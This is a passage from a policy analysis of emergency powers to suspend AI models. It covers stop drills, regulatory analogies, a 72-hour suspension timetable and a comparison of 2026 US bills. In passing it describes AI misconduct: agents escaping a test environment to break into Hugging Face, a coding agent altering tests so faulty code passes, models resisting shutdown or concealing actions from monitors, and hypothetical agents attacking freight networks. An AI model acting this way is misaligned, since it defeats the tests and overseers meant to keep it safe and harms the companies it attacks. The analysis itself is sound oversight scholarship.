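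Drills are better at finding faults than at proving that none remain. Even ten successful drills in a row cannot rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a one-in-four failure rate in real attempts. A holder should therefore change the conditions each time. One drill could fall on a holiday weekend, and another could begin when the chair cannot be contacted. At least one should include an alarm that does not justify an order, because members who only practise stopping may come to treat every alarm as a reason to stop.

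Developers have already carried out parts of such a stop voluntarily. Perez reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal uses of Astra, a model then in development, and moved it into isolated test environments because the company could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability. Anthropic disclosed the same month that it had rolled back part of a model's training in February and frozen some training environments in April. A holder could ask both companies how long each step took and what went wrong. But management chose these steps, so they don't show what would happen if management objected.

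### Powers in daily use and powers in reserve

The holder of an emergency power might hope to protect it by using it often, so that orders become routine. American mine safety is the obvious model. Under the Mine Act, as reproduced by the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), an inspector who finds an imminent danger decides how much of the mine it affects and orders the operator to withdraw nearly everyone from that area. Inspectors issued about 200 withdrawal orders of various kinds during targeted inspections of 111 mines between April and August 2010, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA crackdown yields thousands of citations*. MSHA's *By the Numbers FY 1978-2025* counts 1,777 "elevated enforcement actions" in the 2025 financial year but does not define the term, which may include measures other than withdrawal orders.

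The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is at the other extreme. Until 2011, FDA generally had to rely on voluntary recalls of contaminated food or go to court. Congress then let it order recalls itself. It first did so in April 2018, against a Las Vegas company whose products containing kratom, a plant-based supplement, had tested positive for salmonella. HBW Insight's *Las Vegas Kratom Marketer Rolls Dice On FDA's Mandatory Recall Authority* (2018) reports that officials had expected orders to be rare, because threatening an order could work as well as issuing one. This has some support, since FDA described the case as the third in which it had invoked the power but the first in which a company still declined to recall its products.

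The Environmental Protection Agency went even longer without using its power to suspend a pesticide in an emergency. According to EPA (2024), its suspension of the weedkiller DCPA, sold as Dacthal, on 6 August 2024 was the first such action in almost 40 years. SEJ's *EPA Issues Emergency Ban Of Weedkiller Dacthal, Citing Risks To Unborn* dates the previous one to 1983.

These differences don't prove that frequent use keeps a power safe, because the orders are so unlike one another and the routine ones may simply be easier to issue. A mine inspector stands beside the hazard and closes one area, perhaps for a short time. A pesticide suspension ends a product's sales nationwide, and the EPA has to meet a heightened legal burden to issue one, according to Crowell & Moring's *EPA's First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024).

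The rare orders also went to fairly easy targets. Citeline's *Las Vegas Kratom Marketer Rolls Dice On FDA's Mandatory Recall Authority* reports that the kratom company had been in business for a year and gave up its right to a hearing by not replying. AMVAC, Dacthal's only manufacturer, had failed for years to supply proper data on the pesticide's health effects, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Bans Pesticide Dacthal in Emergency Order Citing Health Risk*.

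A better test is to compare two powers held by the same agency. Besides issuing routine orders, MSHA can put a mine on notice for a pattern of serious violations, after which every further serious violation brings a withdrawal order. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) found that the agency had issued only one such notice since 1977. MSHA did not enforce that notice because a review commission had modified some of the citations behind it. The agency had taken nearly 13 years to write its rules, which included limits that Congress had not imposed. Local offices applied the rules differently for the next 17 years. A computer error later left the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia off a list of candidates for a notice, and an explosion there killed 29 miners in April 2010.

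So thousands of routine orders did not keep the severe power ready for use, but MSHA did use it after the disaster, when it put two mines on notice. Its head called these the first closure orders of that kind since the Mine Act became law, according to Mining Monthly's *Industry, MSHA helping safety improve*. In January 2025 the US Department of Labor reported that notices from 2022 and 2023 remained in force at two Louisiana sites, where inspectors had since issued 96 and 106 withdrawal orders. A notice ends when the site goes 90 days without a withdrawal order or passes an inspection of the whole mine with no serious violations.

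Long disuse of an emergency power does, however, delay action. The EPA's assessment of Dacthal found health risks in May 2023, even for workers wearing protective equipment, according to Food Safety Magazine's *EPA Immediately Suspends Use of Herbicide Dacthal With Emergency Order*. That November the agency lifted an earlier suspension because AMVAC had finally supplied enough data, and it issued the emergency order nine months later.

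Frequent use of a power probably helps to protect it, because staff learn the procedure and companies learn what to expect. This benefit doesn't automatically extend to more severe powers. A holder that regularly demands information from AI developers will get good at that, but it still needs current rules, trained staff and separate drills for suspending a model.

### Choosing the first case

If the holder can choose its first case, a small, clear one is best. The developer loses little and so has less reason to sue, fewer customers can join a dispute, and mistakes are easier to correct. For example, an AI regulator might first hold a release for seven days because the developer has not finished a required safety test. Anyone can check whether the test is late, and the developer can end the hold by finishing the test.

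The FDA's record shows the limits of a small precedent. In March 2026 the agency and state officials linked nine *E. coli* infections to Raw Farm, the largest raw-milk farm in the United States. The farm at first refused to recall its cheese, although the FDA had shown in 2018 that it would order a recall. On 2 April, 18 days after the investigation became public, the farm recalled about $1.5 million of product while still disputing that it had caused the outbreak. Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Response to a Raw Dairy Toxic E* (2026) records that the 2018 order was still the only one. The FDA's power to order a recall may have influenced the farm's decision, but it did not make the farm act promptly.

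A first order against a start-up would have the same weakness, and it could look like bullying a company that cannot afford lawyers. The holder should apply the same published trigger to large developers from the start. It should also avoid a first case against a company with which it already has an unrelated dispute, unless the danger leaves no alternative. If a large emergency comes first, the holder cannot wait for a smaller one.

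The worse temptation is to issue an order for practice. Under the earlier figures, the harm from a short hold and the risk to the power together come to 1.8 units. If the holder values the practice and the precedent at 2 units, a hold looks worthwhile even when there is no danger. The holder should therefore never count the value of practice as a reason for an order.

A staged order would also require the holder to tell the public that an emergency existed when none did. Once that came out, staff, courts and customers would have good reason to doubt the next order. Everyone in a drill should know that it is one and has no legal force, and the developer should agree to its date or at least the period in which it may occur. An unannounced test can safely check whether members answer the telephone, but it would do harm if it withdrew a product from customers.

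### The first 72 hours

The timetable below is for a company's seven-member safety committee or board that is suspending one public model. The body has received alarms from two independent sources, and limits on use would not contain the danger. The timetable starts at the second alarm.

| Hour | Action | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Open an evidence file with both alarms, their sources and the reasons why limits would fail. Copy the logs and weights to the protected store | Both alarms come from the same test or person, or logs are missing |
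| 2–4 | Members write down their judgements separately, then vote. An order needs four votes and a signed one-page finding | Four members cannot be reached, or one votes yes but will not sign |
| 4–5 | Confirm who will carry out the order, and the interim leader who takes over if the chief executive refuses | The interim leader asks for time to think |
| 5 | Send notice to the chief executive, operations staff and cloud suppliers together. Begin moving hospitals and other listed customers to their fallbacks | A supplier disputes the order's authority, or an investor already knows about it |
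| 6 | Tell all staff that salaries will continue, shares will vest on schedule and the company will not itself delay a planned share sale | Staff hear first from a journalist or a rival offering jobs |
| 5–9 | Bring agents to a safe state, then switch off the model region by region | The model still answers requests through a cloud company |
| 9 | Publish the trigger, an outline of the evidence, what stays online, the end date and the restart condition | Executives publicly give a different explanation |
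| 24 | Have one contact point running for customers and officials, and check that every supplier has complied | Customers get conflicting answers |
| 48 | Give full written reasons and hear the developer's management | The holder has to rely on grounds that were not in the evidence file |
| 72 | Receive the referee's provisional findings, then vote to continue, narrow or end the order | The referee is still waiting for access, or nobody has prepared the case for ending the order |

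The 24-hour and 48-hour deadlines follow American food law. The Congressional Research Service explains that the government must have an incident command running within 24 hours of a recall order and must offer the company a hearing within two days. The government then continues, changes or cancels the order. Perez describes similar deadlines in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. A developer could seek reconsideration within 48 hours and get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

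The first nine hours are crowded because resistance can form as quickly as it did at OpenAI in 2023, when the directors stayed silent and others explained their decision for them. The reasons should be drafted before the notice goes out, so that the holder can publish them early if the news leaks.

The promise to staff needs the most preparation. A board can guarantee salaries and vesting dates only if the company has the money and the board has the legal power to commit it. The board cannot guarantee the share price or force an outside investor to complete a purchase, and it should tell staff so, because an employee who later finds that a promise was empty will be angrier than one who was promised nothing. A regulator has less control over pay, but it can state that its order does not require dismissals. A statute could also require developers to keep a reserve for wages during a halt.

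The board should name an interim leader before giving notice, even when the order concerns a model and the chief executive is staying. Most chief executives would probably comply, but if one refuses, a board without a willing substitute has no way to respond. Discovering this after giving notice would be much worse than discovering it an hour before. The substitute should have agreed in writing, months earlier, to carry out any valid order.

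The holder should usually pause if something fails before hour 5. If both alarms came from one source, the evidence supports a milder measure, and if the interim leader hesitates, the holder can approach the next person on its list. After notice has gone out, resistance alone is a poor reason to withdraw the order, because giving way to a threatened walkout shows others how to defeat the next one. The holder should narrow or end the suspension if the evidence weakens, the stop itself is endangering people, or a reviewer finds that the holder had no authority to order it.

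Waiting five hours for the first notice is also too long in some emergencies. If harm is growing by the hour, the developer's engineer on duty should be able to throttle the model at once, under a standing instruction that lapses after 12 hours unless the members vote. The engineer needs a written guarantee against punishment for an honest mistake, or an available stop may go unused again.

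## Judging the proposals of late 2026

Congress has not yet given any American official a stop power written for AI. Four proposals before Congress in December 2026 would each create one, three in the Commerce Department and one in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Bills that have not passed expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

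| Proposal | Sponsors | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Reps. Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Introduced 23 July; in committee |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Reps. Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Introduced 23 July; Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Introduced by early December |
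| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Outline on 19 November, discussion draft by 4 December |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the July bill to its energy and science committees the day it was introduced. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the energy committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". He will lose the chair in January.

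California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires developers to report serious incidents but lets no official stop a model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reports. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that neither the revised bill nor the MONITOR and SAFE proposals would override stronger state laws. California could therefore create its own stop power, and a developer might then face two holders of such a power, with different conditions for restarting a model.

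### The emergency clauses side by side

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and *FRONTIER Act* (2026) have the most detailed emergency clauses. The table uses a copy of the Kill Switch Act dated 13 July and the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's revision still lets the government block dangerous models, but its details may differ. An empty cell means the bill has no such provision.

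| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting an under secretary |
| Trigger | An incident outside testing: interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitors, loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage | A present or impending risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property |
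| Measures | Any proportionate action, including suspending accounts, ending access and shutting the system down | Suspending or restricting all or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use |
| Referee | | Licensed private verifiers, who must report an imminent risk within 72 hours |
| Duration | | 45 days at most for a provisional order; 90 days for a final order, renewable without limit |
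| Court review | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days | Federal district court in Washington, but only after a final order |
| Restart rule | | The holder must lift the order once the developer meets its stated criteria or the risk has passed |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day for each violation, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful ones |

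Both bills name a single cabinet official, so no vote is needed and an order could go out within hours. The consultations are a weak check, partly because the commerce secretary could ignore the advice. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, also leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, so he is hardly a detached adviser. Under the July FRONTIER text, the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them.

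The FRONTIER Act's verifiers come closer to the external referee recommended earlier. They would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to show they are independent of the industry. But each of the largest developers would choose its own verifier from the licensed pool. Gujarat's factories also chose their auditors, and those auditors missed most of the violations. The bill could instead have the Commerce Department assign verifiers by lot, with few other changes.

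### What the numbers mean

The FRONTIER Act could allow earlier intervention than the Kill Switch Act, even though its thresholds are higher (50 deaths against 10, and $1 billion in damage against $100 million). Its thresholds apply to harm that may be coming, while the Kill Switch Act's apply to harm that has already happened. Suppose an AI system does $1 million of damage by the end of the first day, and the total doubles daily. It passes $100 million a week later and $1 billion three days after that. DHS would have to wait that first week before it could rely on the Kill Switch Act's damage threshold. Commerce could act under the FRONTIER Act on the first day if it could show that $1 billion in damage was a "foreseeable and material" risk, though the bill does not define how likely a material risk must be.

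However, DHS would seldom need to count deaths or financial losses, because the other triggers in the Kill Switch Act require no harm. Loss of control includes any case where a model outside testing pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that covers a coding agent that alters a test so that its faulty program appears to pass. Such incidents are common enough to give the Secretary an almost permanent power, limited mainly by the requirement that each order be proportionate.

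The same bill excludes incidents during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so the company could argue that DHS had no power over the episode, even though the agents had left the environment meant to contain them. The drafters may not have had such a case in mind, since their text is dated eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The bill also covers only companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so a well-funded laboratory with no product would be exempt. DHS could change this definition of a covered company by rule.

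The FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use, and its emergency clause applies to any company that has begun training a model above 10²⁶ calculations. The clause's weakness is its high threshold for action, a threat to 50 people or $1 billion of property, which the Hugging Face break-in probably did not meet. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the result as a government that can "see a lot, but still only act on large events". For example, developers would have to report any theft of a model's weights within 72 hours, but the theft alone would not justify a stop order.

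Neither bill would clearly have supported the June order against Anthropic. Under the Kill Switch Act, a way around a model's safeguards is not an incident until something happens. The FRONTIER Act would not settle the argument over whether other models could do the same. One clause supports Anthropic's argument because it covers only help with weapons that is "not publicly available", while another supports the government's because it exempts information people can find elsewhere only if the source is "other than a foundation model". Congress should choose between these tests instead of leaving the choice to the court that hears the first lawsuit.

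The penalties are large but might not deter the largest companies. The Kill Switch Act's fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year, nearly 15 times the annual revenue of the smallest company the act covers. But a developer that earns more than $20 million a day from a model would lose less by paying the fine than by withdrawing the model. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine is half as large, but executives could also face ten years in prison, which would probably deter even those who might treat a fine as a business expense. The FRONTIER Act also requires courts to order compliance without making the government prove irreparable harm. The Kill Switch Act also lets the attorney general sue, but it has no criminal penalty.

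### Safeguards in the FRONTIER Act and ways around them

The July FRONTIER text follows much of the advice in the preceding sections. A final order must give written reasons, and every order must describe any repair that would remove the risk and state the criteria for lifting the order. The developer can apply to have the order lifted and must receive an answer within 14 days. To renew an order, the Secretary needs a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts, which rules out reissuing an order as Hindenburg did with his budget decree. An order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape the order by renaming the model.

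But the effect of the 90-day term still depends on who renews the order. By the earlier formula, a mistaken final order would last about 100 days on average if the Secretary renews carefully and about 1,800 days if the Secretary renews routinely. The bill does not require a court or Congress to approve even the fifth renewal.

The rule on technical evidence requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment before making a finding, but only if the department has published methods for one. This creates a perverse incentive, because the Secretary can avoid assessments by never publishing methods. A deadline for publishing them would remove the incentive.

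Another clause would make the FRONTIER Act the only law under which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued on that ground under another law would be unenforceable. The clause responds directly to the use of export controls in June, but it would bind only officials who cite catastrophic risk, and the June letter cited foreign access and military intelligence. Officials could also still use laws written for other purposes, which give them the weakest legal powers, against dangers too small for the FRONTIER Act.

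### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would use independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any internal or external use. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

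*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, criticised a plan under which CAISI, the government's testing centre, would examine every frontier model but could not block any. Developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on the centre having enough staff to finish on time. Under licensing, a missed deadline would instead hold up the release. That is safer in an emergency, but it lets an understaffed or hostile regulator stop a company without issuing an order, giving reasons or facing a judge. A licensing law therefore needs a deadline after which an independent body decides, so that delay leads to neither automatic approval nor an indefinite ban.

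The SAFE draft also goes furthest in limiting the pace of research. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI require companies to obey limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep humans overseeing the work. CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. It would then face the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over how to measure capability, and the answer would have legal consequences.

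Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. This liability could reduce the need for stop orders, because a company that expects to pay for a break-in has its own reason to stop the model. It would help less against a catastrophe whose damages exceed everything the company owns.

### A disputed attack under two of the bills

Suppose that over a weekend, agents running on a popular public model break into the networks of six freight companies. The damage so far is $15 million, and nobody is hurt. Based on a security firm's logs, the agents appear to have chosen these targets themselves while doing an unrelated task. The developer refuses to restrict the model, saying that the logs are incomplete and that a criminal using a stolen account directed the attack.

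The damage is far below the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold, so DHS would have to find that the incident was a loss of control or one of the other types that require no damage. Whether it was a loss of control depends on the fact in dispute. If a criminal directed the agents and counts as the model's operator, it was not, because the agents were doing what their operator intended. But the bill sets no standard of proof, so the Secretary could accept the security firm's account and issue an order on Monday.

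The developer would have to comply as soon as practicable. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if no answer came within five days, the request would fail. The bill gives the developer no right to see the logs, and the official who issued the order would also weigh the developer's objections. The appeals court would have no deadline. If the developer closed the route on the tenth day that the agents had used, the time for asking DHS to reconsider would have passed, nothing would oblige the department to examine the repair, and the order would have no end date.

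So this power would work well in the first week and badly afterwards. If the developer's account later proved correct, DHS would have shut down a popular model by mistake, without a check by any independent body. DHS would keep the power, but its next order would meet much more resistance.

Who directed the agents would matter less under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill covers both cyberattacks that a model carries out alone and a model's help with cyber weapons. Commerce would have to show that a $15 million intrusion could soon become a $1 billion disaster. It might succeed if the six companies run major ports, but if they are ordinary hauliers, it would probably have no power to act under the bill.

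If Commerce could make that case, it could issue a provisional order on Monday limited to agents with network access, leaving other customers unaffected. It could skip advance notice if it explained in writing why the danger left no time for it. Congress would get a copy within three days. If the developer asked for a hearing the next day, Commerce would have to show it the evidence, carry the burden of proof and decide within 30 days. The order would lapse a week later unless a final order replaced it. If the developer completed its repair on the tenth day and applied immediately, it would have an answer by the 24th day.

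The department could also tell a licensed verifier to investigate the disputed logs if the developer is among the largest companies. But the bill sets no deadline for the investigation, and the Secretary would choose the hearing officer.

The FRONTIER Act is weakest on court review. No court could hear an ordinary challenge to a provisional order until a final order followed. If Commerce let the provisional order lapse, that review might never happen, so a Secretary could take a model offline for up to 45 days and avoid a ruling. The June order similarly ended after 18 days without one. Requiring a preliminary hearing before a judge within a week would fix this, and the order could stay in force in the meantime.

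The FRONTIER Act is the better foundation of the two because it sets out how an order ends. A lower tier for short holds, perhaps seven days on evidence of a serious attack of any size, would improve it. The Kill Switch Act needs an expiry date, a restart rule and an independent fact-finder. Its exclusion for testing should end once a model affects anything outside the test.

### Political misuse and free speech

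Some opponents of stop powers fear the official who holds the power more than the AI system it would stop. They argue that a system consulted by hundreds of millions of people is closer to a library or a newspaper than to an oil rig, so an official who suspends it controls what people can read, ask and write. A president could also threaten to use the power against a company whose models or executives criticise the government. There is some evidence for this fear, since a federal judge found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

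American courts are especially suspicious of orders that block speech before anyone has judged it unlawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film-licensing system. It held that a censor must bear the burden of proof and get a prompt court ruling, and that any restraint before the ruling must be brief. A 45-day order that judges cannot review fits those rules badly. The FRONTIER Act does let courts hear claims that its emergency section, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. But a developer might not qualify if it accepts the statute and claims only that one order punished it for its opinions.

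Courts have not settled whether these rules apply to a model's answers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. An order that stops agents from breaking into networks would be much easier to defend than one that stops a model from answering questions, which is another reason to prefer narrow restrictions to full suspension.

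The sponsors base their case on the need for human control. In *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, Moran says that AI should keep advancing, but that good stewardship requires people to remain able to control it. The bill has a sponsor from each party and requires a report to Congress on every order, but sets no deadline for the report.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, since a broad definition of loss of control would give a hostile official an easy pretext. But rejecting the bills would not remove the danger, because officials have already stopped a model under an export law, with an unpublished letter and no hearing. A statute that requires reasons, evidence and an end date would make retaliation harder than it is now. Both bills should also forbid orders based on a developer's political views or on lawful opinions in a model's answers.

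### The switch and the people who depend on the model

The Kill Switch Act partly meets the objection that a compulsory off switch would attract attackers, because the developer would keep the controls and DHS would only send it an order. But DHS would also collect confidential information from every covered company, possibly including how its shutdown controls work. The bill exempts this material from public disclosure, but that would not deter a foreign intelligence service from trying to steal it. DHS should verify the controls at each company and avoid keeping detailed plans of them.

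TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a slowdown or shutdown could disrupt companies that have built their operations on a model, as the June order did.

The Kill Switch Act would require a developer to tell users about an order where practicable. When DHS writes its rules on shutdown controls, it must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require a way to move operations to a backup or an earlier model. The emergency clause does not repeat those duties. A Secretary acting in a hurry could therefore overlook a hospital that uses the model, since only the general requirement of proportionality would call for considering it. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because an order can apply to particular people, uses or channels and so leave hospitals connected.

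Protecting dependent users is a good reason to write these duties into the emergency clause, but a weaker reason to have no clause. A model that is attacking other systems may harm those users too, and a sudden stop under a poorly suited law would protect them less than a clause with these duties.

### Too weak or too slow

Other critics think the bills would do too little. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of the three Commerce proposals, but object that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately, so for more than a year the commerce secretary could halt a model without the embedded evaluators who are supposed to supply the facts. Congress could reduce that risk by giving existing CAISI staff access to the companies from the first day.

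The Kill Switch Act's timetable, by contrast, looks too fast. DHS, through its cybersecurity agency, would have 90 days to write the rules on shutdown controls. The same agency is responsible for a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, and the Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. If the rules were late, DHS could still issue orders, but it might order a shutdown that the developer had never prepared to carry out.

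Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. These thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's, but the draft covers fewer dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. Registered evaluators, whom the laboratories could pay, would report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The draft would also override some state laws.

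Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that the bill would arguably make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. That is plausible, since a narrow statute can remove improvised powers without fully replacing them. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on. The company has an obvious interest in a high threshold after the June order, but it also had good reason to want a clear one.

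Schiff argues for acting soon in his September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He says Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves, and he wants independent monitors inside every AI company, not only those that volunteer. The comparison with social media supports having some law, but it gives little guidance on which emergency powers to include.

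Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further. His September bill, described in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and pause advanced development until new federal safety rules exist. For someone who thinks the next generation of models may be uncontrollable, a power to react to incidents comes too late, because the first serious incident might be impossible to stop. A pause would also spare officials from judging each disputed log under pressure.

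But a pause is a long stop order, and it needs the same provisions. Whether new rules exist is easy to verify, but it is a poor measure of safety, since Congress could write weak rules to end the pause or argue for years over strong ones. The pause would also apply to every developer at once, including those with no fault to repair, which would give the whole industry a reason to resist together.
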